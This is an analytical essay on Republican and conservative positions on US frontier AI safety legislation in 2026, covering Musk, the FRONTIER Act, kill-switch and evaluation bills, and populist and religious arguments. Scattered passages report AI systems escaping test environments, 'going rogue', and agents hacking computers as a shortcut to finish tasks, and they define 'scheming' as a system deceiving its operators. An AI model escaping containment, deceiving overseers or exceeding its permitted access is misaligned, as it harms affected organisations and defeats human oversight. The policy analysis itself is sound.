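His mood had changed too. A partial transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), records him predicting that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and that people would probably not be in control in ten. He said he could see no way to stop the momentum and that "even if there was a stop button, we probably shouldn't press it", since the most likely outcome was abundance for everyone. He described his philosophy at this point as "Let's enjoy the ride". When the interviewer asked if he still saw a 10 to 20 percent chance of killer robots ending humanity,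 he talked about the heat death of the universe and neither repeated nor withdrew the figure.

Musk recorded the interview the day before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so the plan was not a response to it.

### "Dario is right" and "Brave New World"

By August 2026 Musk was warning about AI and pushing to expand his own AI business within days of each other. He told SpaceX staff, in a talk the company posted on 11 August, that "we must win on AI" and that the company, which had absorbed xAI, should go from 1.4 gigawatts of AI computing to 10 by the end of 2027. Four days later he posted "I hope AI is nice to us" in reply to an investor who had written that nobody can create God and put him on a leash.

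When Dario Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, Musk shared his essay within about an hour and wrote "Dario is right". *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) notes that Musk also reshared the Economist interview about peer review, which makes it hard to tell what he was agreeing to. Amodei wanted laboratories to slow the growth of their models' abilities, give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and eventually reach a global agreement, whereas a week or two of review by rivals would hardly slow anyone. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators with that access, but Musk promised nothing in his post.

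Trump dismissed the idea even before his "hoax" posts, telling reporters at his golf resort in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). On 17 September the newsletter writer Aldo Grech observed that neither Musk nor Altman had since defended the position they had endorsed (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). At the end of the month Musk sat on Trump's left at a White House lunch where Trump announced a voluntary accord with AI companies and praised their "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). Musk had proposed a similar arrangement in July, with industry policing itself and the government in reserve.

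On 5 November, Musk shared a post by Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, and wrote, "It's a Brave New World." Ansari had written after the midterms that her party's agenda on "day 1" should include a pause on advanced AI development, regulation of the industry and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in most fields. She already supported a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would halt advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violations.

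In *It's a Brave New World*, Roy (2026) took this as criticism and noted that Musk did not explain it. The phrase is the title of Aldous Huxley's dystopian novel, so it could be a criticism of the ban or a gloomy remark about AI. Criticism of the ban is more likely, because Musk had said in July that people probably shouldn't press a stop button. Three and a half years earlier, he had signed a letter asking for a pause.

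### Four ways to read the record

Sincere fear best explains the beginning of Musk's record. He was warning about AI before he owned a company that competed in it and before he supported Republicans, and in 2024 he backed SB 1047, which would have bound him and which most of his industry opposed. In 2026 he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that he worried about a "Terminator outcome", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What Did Dario Amodei Say About Slowing Down AI Development?* That testimony deserves less weight than his warnings from a decade earlier because it helped his case, which accused OpenAI of abandoning its original mission.

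The usual objection is that nobody who feared AI this much would race to build it. By July 2023, four months after the pause letter, Musk and Altman were competing to create a superintelligence that would save humanity from extinction, according to a headline (Hagy 2023, *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing to create*). Musk said in the Economist interview that he had held back for a long time, that founding OpenAI had sped AI up against his intentions, and that one could "be sad about it or join the club". Someone who fears AI could consistently hold this position, but it is also very convenient for the owner of an AI company.

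The suspicion that Musk wanted to burden rivals has some support. He registered xAI in the same month as the pause letter, when a six-month halt at the frontier would have given a newcomer time to catch up. He was suing OpenAI when he endorsed SB 1047. Zimmermann (2026) reported in *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* that Musk admitted in July 2026 that he had been "clearly wrong" about Anthropic and that no company had released a model as good as its best. Because xAI was behind, it also stood to gain from a slowdown. Two weeks after the admission, Musk proposed a system that would give xAI an early look at every model Anthropic made.

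But this theory does not explain Musk's behavior in May 2026. The testing order was a response to Anthropic's model and could have delayed releases by the two companies he most wanted to beat. If he had been trying to slow them down, he would have pressed Trump to sign it. Instead, he either worked against the order or paid it no attention. The theory also fits SB 1047 only loosely, since the bill would have applied to xAI too, then a newcomer.

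It is also possible that Musk wants some kinds of regulation and not others. CleanTechnica's *Has Musk Given Up On AI Regulation?*, an opinion piece from early 2025, described him as favoring controls on existential risk while opposing rules on hate speech and misinformation. The Colorado suit fits this description well, as does xAI's response in 2025 to the European Union's code of practice, a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI law. xAI signed the chapter on safety and security, which covers the gravest risks, but declined the ones on transparency and copyright. The May order does not fit, because it contained nothing about speech or discrimination. If the reports of his role are true, Musk helped stop a mild measure aimed at the danger he says he fears.

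The evidence that Musk changed his mind comes mostly from his own statements. In 2024 he compared AI to other products that the government regulates for safety. In 2026 he doubted that officials could judge whether a model was safe to release. These statements do not fully contradict each other, since SB 1047 did not ask officials to approve releases. His views on stopping AI changed more clearly. He signed a call for a pause in 2023, but by 2026 he thought that stopping AI would probably be a mistake.

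A combination of these explanations fits better than any one alone. Musk seems to have feared AI and disliked rules about discrimination throughout, but lost confidence that a law could do much about the danger. He now expects AI to make up 99 percent of SpaceX's value within four or five years, which must make that loss of confidence easier to accept. This is an inference from a few short posts and one long interview, and a clear statement from him on any pending frontier bill would be better evidence.

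### His value as evidence against the partisan charge

Musk's August 2024 post is good evidence against the claim that only Democrats support frontier safety rules. He was a prominent supporter of the Republican nominee, and he asked California to put legal duties on AI developers because of the risk to the public. He was new to the party, but Trump's version of the claim makes no exception for newcomers.

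Musk's support for SB 1047 is poor evidence of his position in 2026. His comment "Dario is right" endorsed an essay, and the July plan would begin as a voluntary arrangement among companies. Describing him as a current conservative supporter of frontier AI regulation overstates what he has said since SB 1047.

Musk's example also does not show that conservative ideas lead people to support AI safety regulation. He came to fear AI while he was voting for Democrats, so a critic could say the fear is left over from that time. But he kept it after changing parties, which he might not have done if it were only a sign of Democratic loyalty.

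Musk is more direct evidence against the claim that Democratic donors are behind the movement. He is the world's richest man, so a grant could not have bought his support, and he was funding AI safety research himself in 2015. In 2026 he spent around $250 million on Republican congressional candidates, according to an NBC News figure quoted in Rediff's *Brave new world* (2026). Trump's post called the people behind the warnings "Radical Left Dumocrats," a group that would have to include Musk, one of the Republican Party's largest donors.

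Musk has shown little willingness to oppose Trump on AI regulation. He endorsed SB 1047 when Trump had said little about state AI laws, and he agreed with Amodei's idea before Trump rejected it. In the days after Trump took a position, Musk did not publicly dispute it. Several Republicans in Congress have gone further, despite having much more to lose.

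## Republicans in Congress who argue from national security

In April 2024 Mitt Romney, then a Republican senator from Utah and the party's 2012 presidential nominee, proposed a framework for federal licensing of frontier models. He published it with Jerry Moran (a Kansas Republican), Jack Reed (a Rhode Island Democrat) and Angus King (a Maine independent who sits with the Democrats). It covered only the risks of biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks. It would have applied first to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and were either general-purpose or built for fields such as bioengineering and cybersecurity.

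Developers would have had to notify a federal overseer before training such a model, protect it against theft, and obtain a license before releasing it. The license review would have considered only the safeguards against those four dangers. Companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing power would have had to verify their customers' identities. The senators did not choose an overseer but suggested a body drawn from several agencies, an existing department such as Commerce or Energy, or a new agency.

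In December 2024, about two weeks before he left the Senate, Romney introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, joined the original four as a sponsor. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

The framework shows that some Republicans wanted to impose legal duties on AI developers before Mythos, the Hugging Face break-in or Trump's return to office. Its license requirement was also stricter than the two main House bills Republicans sponsored in 2026, which don't make companies wait for permission to release a model.

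### The argument for a narrow federal rule

Most conservatives think that defending the country against biological, nuclear and cyber attack is the federal government's job. A Republican can therefore support a rule about those dangers without accepting a larger federal role in the rest of the economy. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote on X that he was working on legislation about "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", as reported by Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*.

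Bullock (2026), who researches AI law and is not a member of Congress, makes the fullest argument for federal action in *Congress Should Do Something*. Bullock argues that the federal government has far more expertise and money for complex regulation than any state, and is the only body that can realistically take charge of a high-stakes national security project. In Bullock's view, the government should start building that expertise before a crisis because it cannot do so in days or months.

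The sponsors also stress how few companies they would regulate. Representative Scott Franklin of Florida said the FRONTIER Act, the main House bill, concerned "only the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models, and that smaller firms could spend their time on new technology instead of paperwork. Representative Erin Houchin of Indiana cited the OpenAI system that had just broken out of its test environment. She said such incidents should not stay secret, and that the United States needs both innovation and guardrails to stay ahead of its adversaries. Both statements appear in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

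The national security argument is easiest to make about misuse, where a terrorist or a hostile state uses a model as a weapon. It is harder to make about loss of control, where the threat comes from the model itself and no foreign enemy is involved. The two House bills cover both loss of control and cyberattacks. Cruz's post mentioned neither, although that summer's incidents involved both.

### The FRONTIER Act

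Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The other original co-sponsors were the Republicans Franklin and Houchin and the Democrats Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). By 18 November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

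The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The draft ran to 269 pages and had separate titles on frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The sponsors revised its frontier provisions over seven weeks of outside comment to produce the FRONTIER Act, according to a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

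The bill uses the 10^26 threshold and defines catastrophic risk almost exactly as SB 53 does. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that increase with the size of the developer:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model's abilities, intended uses and risk assessments, and must report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.
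- A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must also publish a safety plan, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it does.
- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, must also retain a federally licensed "independent verification organization", which assesses its safety work continuously and can see unredacted records at any time.

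The spending test closes a gap in SB 53, whose heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A well-funded newcomer with few customers could stay below California's threshold for years. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would count as a large developer once it had spent $1 billion, provided it had some revenue. This weakens the claim that such rules are written to protect established companies, although a rich start-up would have to bear the cost of complying.

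The bill also requires the verifier to go beyond SB 53's test of whether a company follows its own plan and judge whether the company has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. It defines that level as the point where a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. There is no agreed method for weighing commercial and scientific benefits against a small chance of mass death, so much would depend on the verifier's judgment.

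It would also depend on the verifier's independence. Bullock warns that when AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors compete to cause the least trouble. He thinks Illinois's audit law has this weakness and that federal licensing could correct it. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department license the verifiers and Congress's audit agency report annually on their independence. But Trahan's office describes no specific consequence for a company that receives a poor assessment, except when a catastrophe is imminent. Bullock had criticized the June draft for a similar gap.

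If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last up to 90 days, renewable only with a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and willful violations would be crimes.

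This is a large power, but the bill would also limit what officials can do. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration used export-control law to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock writes that this in effect forced the company to withdraw the model from the public, without due process and on uncertain legal authority. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through the emergency order. Whether that would have prevented the June order depends on the grounds the government gave for it. Still, a Republican who distrusts regulators could support the bill because officials have already restricted a model without it.

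Some safety advocates thought the bill was too weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the bill gave employees no way to report violations. Another Republican, Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa, has a bill on this point. It would protect AI workers who warn the government of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, even if their employer has broken no law. Bullock calls it the gold standard for such legislation.

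### What each version does to state laws

Republicans who want federal frontier rules usually want them to replace state rules. The scope of that replacement has changed with each version of the Obernolte–Trahan proposal.

| Version | State laws that would give way | State laws that would survive |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | For three years, laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model | Generally applicable laws; rules on activities after a model's deployment |
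| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports | Generally applicable laws; rules for businesses and people using AI; laws protecting minors; rules on the state's own purchases |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Laws weaker than the federal one | Laws that protect the public more than the federal one |

The June draft was worded very broadly. Bullock expected courts to judge state laws by their practical effect rather than their names, so that the draft would override any law a company could obey only by changing how it trains a model. He thought this would include a Texas law that, among other things, bans developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and perhaps many states' laws on children's chatbots. He considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but worse than nothing if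 enacted as written, because it would also block stronger state laws through 2029. According to DLA Piper, the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release.

The July bill addressed much of this criticism. Trahan's office says it targets SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, so the states would lose their frontier safety laws in exchange for a federal one. However, the bill bans "new" state obligations, which a court could read as sparing laws already in force. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that the bill would preempt state laws for three years, but that limit comes from the June draft, and the section-by-section account of the July bill contains no expiry date.

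On 19 November, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan released an outline that would turn the clause into a federal minimum, which states could exceed. She had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

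His decision will help show his motives. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, and Bullock writes that he spent months looking for a Democrat who would sign a bill overriding those laws. He may have accepted safety rules only to get preemption, but he could have sought it with far weaker duties attached, and he put his name to an emergency power that the White House had not requested. If he stays with the bill after losing the preemption he wanted, that would be strong evidence that he values the safety rules for their own sake. If he leaves, he may simply believe that such duties are tolerable only under one national rule.

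### The kill-switch bill

Also on 23 July, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. A kill switch here means the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down an AI system. The bill covers companies earning at least $500 million a year from a model trained with more than $100 million of computing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, would update the definitions each year.

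The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, would require covered companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, and suspend particular accounts or patterns of use that the company or the government had identified as dangerous. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* lists the triggers as a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The penalty for defying an order would be up to $20 million a day. The bill also calls for a graduated response, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

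Moran presents the kill-switch requirement as compatible with AI progress. In Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026), he said that AI would keep advancing, "and it should", and that the question of control called for "achievable policy". Lieu supports the same requirement but puts much more weight on loss of control, warning that powerful systems can "go rogue" or resist human intervention.

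The bills from Moran and Obernolte would let different departments stop a model, at different times. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary act before any harm occurs, if a catastrophe on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage is imminent. The kill-switch bill sets a much lower threshold for harm but allows orders only after an incident. The two bills conflict as written, because the FRONTIER Act would make Commerce's emergency order the only federal power of its kind.

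Josh Hawley's bill with Richard Blumenthal would put testing in the Energy Department. A bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee would require large developers to write protocols for catastrophic risk and report regularly to Homeland Security, and would override state laws on the subject, according to a summary from her office. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana wants a mandatory kill switch controlled by companies rather than the government. In September he planned to ask the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that anything more ambitious "would be impossible" before the midterms.

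Which department oversees AI safety affects how well the national-security label fits. Trump's June order gave the National Security Agency the lead in evaluating models' offensive cyber abilities under a voluntary program. Obernolte's co-sponsors defend the bill partly on security grounds, but Trahan, its main Democratic author, told an audience in September that it kept AI safety in the Commerce Department, where the public could see it, instead of burying it in the national security apparatus.

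In November, Crowell & Moring reported that Lieu planned to push the kill-switch bill in the next Congress. The House had by then taken no recorded action on it beyond its introduction. Lau and colleagues report that Moran has since become one of three co-chairs of a new House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer. An Associated Press story carried in WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* credited three Democrats with launching the caucus and did not mention Moran.

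### Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar

The Senate talks involved more powerful Republicans but produced less. John Thune, the majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had advanced a bill on AI innovation and accountability out of committee in the previous Congress, and in September 2026 they were building on it with Cruz. A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned, warning that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that his resignation largely motivated the bill. But Thune and Klobuchar already had a bill to build on, so the resignation more likely gave them a reason to hurry.

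On 10 September Gold's sources called the senators' plan the only AI safety bill with a chance before 2027 and said the senators might introduce it within a week. On 15 September, the day after Trump's "hoax" posts, Thune called it the "right approach" but wondered whether it would get "any traction". John Barrasso, the Republican whip, saw no prospect of a vote. By 29 September the talks had stopped. Cruz said the two parties did not yet agree on the text, so his committee could take it up only in the lame-duck session between the election and January. "I'm frustrated by that," he told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

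None of the senators has explained publicly what they could not agree on. State laws are a plausible sticking point. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not in the talks, but she had said she opposed a light-touch approach and would not accept preemption if the federal standard was too weak. Trump's opposition probably made a deal harder, though it doesn't explain a disagreement between the parties.

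Cruz's part in the talks is compatible with his championing the moratorium on state AI laws in the Senate in 2025, because the moratorium would have restricted the states and left Congress free to regulate. Someone who thinks 50 sets of rules would slow American companies can consistently want one set, and would want it to cover the dangers that are most clearly a federal responsibility. A bill confined to biological and nuclear risk would also leave out algorithmic discrimination, misinformation and the other subjects that lead David Sacks to call AI regulation "woke".

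Cruz may also have a tactical reason to support a federal safety law. Such a law is the most obvious thing Republicans can offer Democrats in return for overriding state laws, and both Obernolte and Blackburn have paired the two. The senators had not released their text, so it is unknown whether Cruz intended the same exchange. If he did, his support would be conditional, as most legislators' support is, but the law would still bind the companies.

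Cruz did not change his view after the election, which put him in the incoming minority. In November he said he hoped that in the next Congress the parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", though Trump had by then spent two months dismissing the danger. Cruz's statement did not commit him to any particular bill, and the legislation he worked on had still not appeared.

### The lead over China

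House Speaker Mike Johnson gave the main Republican objection at a press conference on 15 September. He said the companies could "self-police" and slow down if they wanted to, but the country could not have a moratorium on AI development "because then we will lose our edge to China".

That is a strong argument against the Sanders–Casar proposal to halt advanced AI development, but a much weaker one against the bills that Republicans sponsor. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could release a model on the same day it published the required report. The government could delay the release only through an emergency order, and a model dangerous enough to justify one would threaten Americans first. The kill-switch bill requires companies to build a capability they would not normally use.

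The bills would still have drawbacks. Audits and verifiers would take up skilled staff's time, and a cautious company might delay releasing a model while it argued with its verifier. A later administration could use renewable emergency orders aggressively, the kind of escalation that Sacks reportedly warned Trump about in May. The FRONTIER Act partly guards against this. Officials could raise its computing, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but Trahan's office describes no power to lower them, so extending the rules to smaller companies would take another act of Congress. But officials could also set minimum requirements for safety plans, and a hostile Under Secretary could make those onerous.

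Houchin replies that guardrails help the country stay ahead, and Obernolte says the bill would keep the United States "the global leader in AI". Neither explains how in these statements, but one way is through security. The bill requires large developers to plan for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and requires every frontier developer to report unauthorized access to them. A rival who stole the weights would get the model without paying to train it. A law that made theft harder and exposed it sooner would help preserve the lead that Johnson wants to protect. Rivals could also learn something about American models from published reports, which is presumably why the bill allows companies to remove material for national security reasons.

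Neither side has estimated how much such rules would slow American companies. Five months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic released Fable 5, which is weak evidence that light rules like SB 53's slow companies little. The FRONTIER Act's duties are heavier, so they could slow companies more.

Johnson does accept legal limits on chips in the contest with China. In November he backed adding export restrictions to the annual defense bill, according to Lau and colleagues. Treating chip controls and safety rules differently makes sense if China is the only danger, because chip controls slow China while safety rules burden American laboratories. It is harder to justify if an American model could itself cause a catastrophe, a possibility Houchin raised.

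Some Republicans take a position between Johnson's and that of the sponsors, and would have the companies draft rules first. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was retiring, rejected Trump's claim that the danger was a hoax but wanted the industry to work out its own rules in something like a Manhattan Project. Congress could then write some of those rules into law.

### Votes in the new Congress

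Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 must start again. Democrats will then decide which bills reach the floor. Cantwell, who is in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee, favors enforceable federal standards and independent audits before release, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. These measures go well beyond what Cruz has endorsed. He has also objected to moving AI from existing committees to a special one, saying it "makes no sense".

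Democrats will still need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so a party with 56 seats must find four more. If Trump vetoed a frontier safety law, overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, including at least 11 Republican senators and, with every member voting, about 31 House Republicans. Three of the six original sponsors of the FRONTIER Act were Republicans.

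## Populist and religious conservatives

The Republicans behind the main House bills mostly want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and foreign rivals. Populist conservatives are at least as suspicious of the American companies that build the models. In their view, a few unelected executives are trying to make machines that could replace people or rule them, and some of those executives admit they may lose control of the machines. Populists object that the public would suffer the harm but has had no say in the project. They think the government has to restrain the companies, which are racing one another and will not stop by themselves.

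In May 2026, more than 60 of Trump's allies made a version of this argument in a letter to him. "We know that we cannot trust these companies to police themselves," they wrote, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026). They added that America had not become great by letting "unelected elites" experiment on the public "without safeguards or accountability".

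The argument does not depend on how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who doubts that superintelligence will ever arrive can still object to private companies trying to build it without public consent. Populists can therefore easily agree on the complaint, but it leaves open what they want the government to do. Acting on it would also mean giving the state a good deal of power over private business, which many conservatives are reluctant to do.

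### The religious argument

Many religious conservatives reach the same conclusion from a belief about human nature. In *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Woolf quotes Brendan Steinhauser, a campaign strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that urges caution. Steinhauser described the evangelical belief that God created people in his image and gave them a special place on earth, and that they "are not to be superseded by anything else". He called this the crux of what is happening on the right.

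Joe Allen works on *War Room*, the podcast of Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and wrote *Dark Aeon*, a book attacking transhumanism, the ambition to use technology to go beyond human limits. Bannon wrote the foreword. Allen told Woolf that AI developers want to copy the human mind and then create something greater, "a de facto God", and he ranked this among the most blasphemous things anyone could attempt. He describes himself as a heterodox Christian and thinks even a committed atheist should find the plan disturbing. Kahn reported that many religious Christians see AI as a "false god".

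This belief alone does not justify a federal law, since Christians consider many things sinful without wanting to ban them. Populists offer a reason for the state to act when they argue that the companies are imposing their project on people who never agreed to it. This may be why the religious and populist arguments so often appear together.

Allen's religious objection supports a ban on superintelligence more naturally than it supports audits or safety plans. A company that built a superintelligence, kept it under control and passed every test would satisfy frontier safety rules, but it would still have made what Allen calls blasphemous. Steinhauser's version of the argument is closer to the concerns of safety law, because a system that nobody could correct or shut down would, in a practical sense, have superseded the people who built it.

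Not all religious conservatives want to slow AI down. In May 2025 a group of Christian ministers wrote to the White House asking for caution, but they said they wanted the AI revolution "accelerating responsibly", not slowing. They urged people to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. One signatory, the pastor and teacher Jeff Grenell, was concerned about how people use chatbots. He told Woolf that he worried about AI replacing critical thought, and that he lets trainee pastors use it for an outline but not a manuscript. The letter is evidence of religious unease about AI, but it is weak evidence of support for frontier safety rules, since nothing Woolf quotes from it asks for a law.

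### Hawley's evaluation bill

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has done more than any other populist to turn these worries into legislation. In the previous Congress, he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, published a framework for AI guardrails (Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech*). In the summer of 2025, Hawley and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia both opposed the moratorium on state AI laws. On 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

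The bill covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it. The duties would apply to anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for interstate or foreign commerce, and they would begin with the steps to start a training run. Unlike SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, the bill does not reserve its heavier duties for companies with large revenues. A small firm that substantially modified a very large open model would have the same obligations as the company that made it.

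The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program, and covered developers would have to take part. On request, they would have to hand over the system's code, training data, model weights, and details of its design and training. A developer that did not comply could not sell the system, give outsiders access to it or release it as open source. The fine for violations would be at least $1 million a day and, unlike SB 53's, would have no maximum.

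The department would run classified tests, including attempts by skilled testers to get past a model's safeguards, and would give each developer a report on the risks it found. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a recommended plan for permanent federal oversight, covering standards, certification and licensing, and then update it every year. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

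Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* accurately described the bill as forcing developers to submit their models for testing before release, but the bill does not set a standard that the models must meet. A company that took part and handed over its materials could legally release a model that had performed badly in the tests. The bill would give the government a great deal of information about frontier models but, unlike the FRONTIER Act, no new power to stop one.

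Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) predicted that the bill would turn into active regulation. The review acknowledged that the bill gave the Energy Department no authority to regulate developers, but called it "a de facto regulatory scheme" because of the compulsory disclosure and the fines. The bill gives some grounds for this prediction because it asks for a plan for permanent oversight, but Congress would have to pass another law to put the plan into effect. The review also noted that the bill provided no new money, which could make it hard for the department to test the models properly.

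S. 2938 addresses loss of control and superintelligence more directly than either of the main House bills. Under the bill, the department would help Congress judge whether AI systems could escape human control or "pose existential threats to humanity". If superintelligence seemed likely, the department would prepare options for preventing or managing it, including "potential nationalization". A free-market conservative would find that option alarming, and it shows how much government power over the industry Hawley is willing to consider.

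The bill's definitions are broad. The program would collect evidence on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control, weaponization by a foreign adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", in which a system deceives the people who run it. They also include "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets", which seems hard to measure by testing a single model. Loss of control includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", a phrase that could cover ordinary software errors.

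These broad definitions would do limited harm in a program that only gathers information, but they would matter much more if a later Congress used them to decide which companies got a license. David Sacks's complaint that AI safety rules serve other political aims has some force here, although protecting jobs and limiting corporate power are Hawley's aims as much as any Democrat's.

Hawley had little support from his own party. AIP's legislative tracker, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, listed Blumenthal as the bill's only co-sponsor in November 2025. The bill went to the Commerce Committee, whose chair, Ted Cruz, had opposed Hawley in the moratorium fight. Hawley had more success with the GUARD Act, introduced a month after S. 2938. It would ban AI companions for minors. Its first co-sponsors included Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, according to his office's *Hawley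 Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025). The Judiciary Committee approved the act unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to Biometric Update's *US lawmakers move to restrict AI chatbots used by kids*.

### From testing to liability

After the Hugging Face break-in, Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI in September 2026. He told Sam Altman, its chief executive, that Americans deserved to know about this and other cases of "AI models going rogue", according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*. Days later he and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to demand a vote on S. 2938. They argued that the recent hacks by swarms of AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage they could do, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", as Solender reported. Neither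 chamber had scheduled a vote when Hawley held a hearing on "rogue AI" on 30 September.

Hawley told the hearing that AI agents are a product, and that a company that makes one recklessly should pay if it crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reported that this put him at odds with much of his party and the White House. The day before, Trump had announced a voluntary accord with AI companies, calling it "morally binding". Blumenthal replied that companies could choose to stop being morally bound, according to Krishnan's *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (2026).

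MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Hawley said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence. He objected to executives who say their products are out of control but accept no responsibility for them, summing up their position as "all of this talk about the end of the world, but don't blame us". This argument is effective because it holds whether or not the warnings are true. If they are true, the companies are endangering the public, and if the companies are exaggerating, they have no excuse for the damage their agents cause.

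Hawley also rejected several policies that he said AI executives supported, including an antitrust exemption that would let companies cooperate and a role for the companies in writing the rules. A senator who wanted to help Anthropic or OpenAI against smaller rivals would have had little reason to oppose these policies. Hawley shares Sacks's suspicion that big AI companies want rules that suit them, but he concludes that the government should write stricter rules without their help.

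On 1 October Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would change the scope of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that the law generally requires someone to have broken into a computer intentionally or knowingly. The law is therefore hard to apply when an AI agent hacks into a computer without the company's knowledge because that was the quickest way to finish a task.

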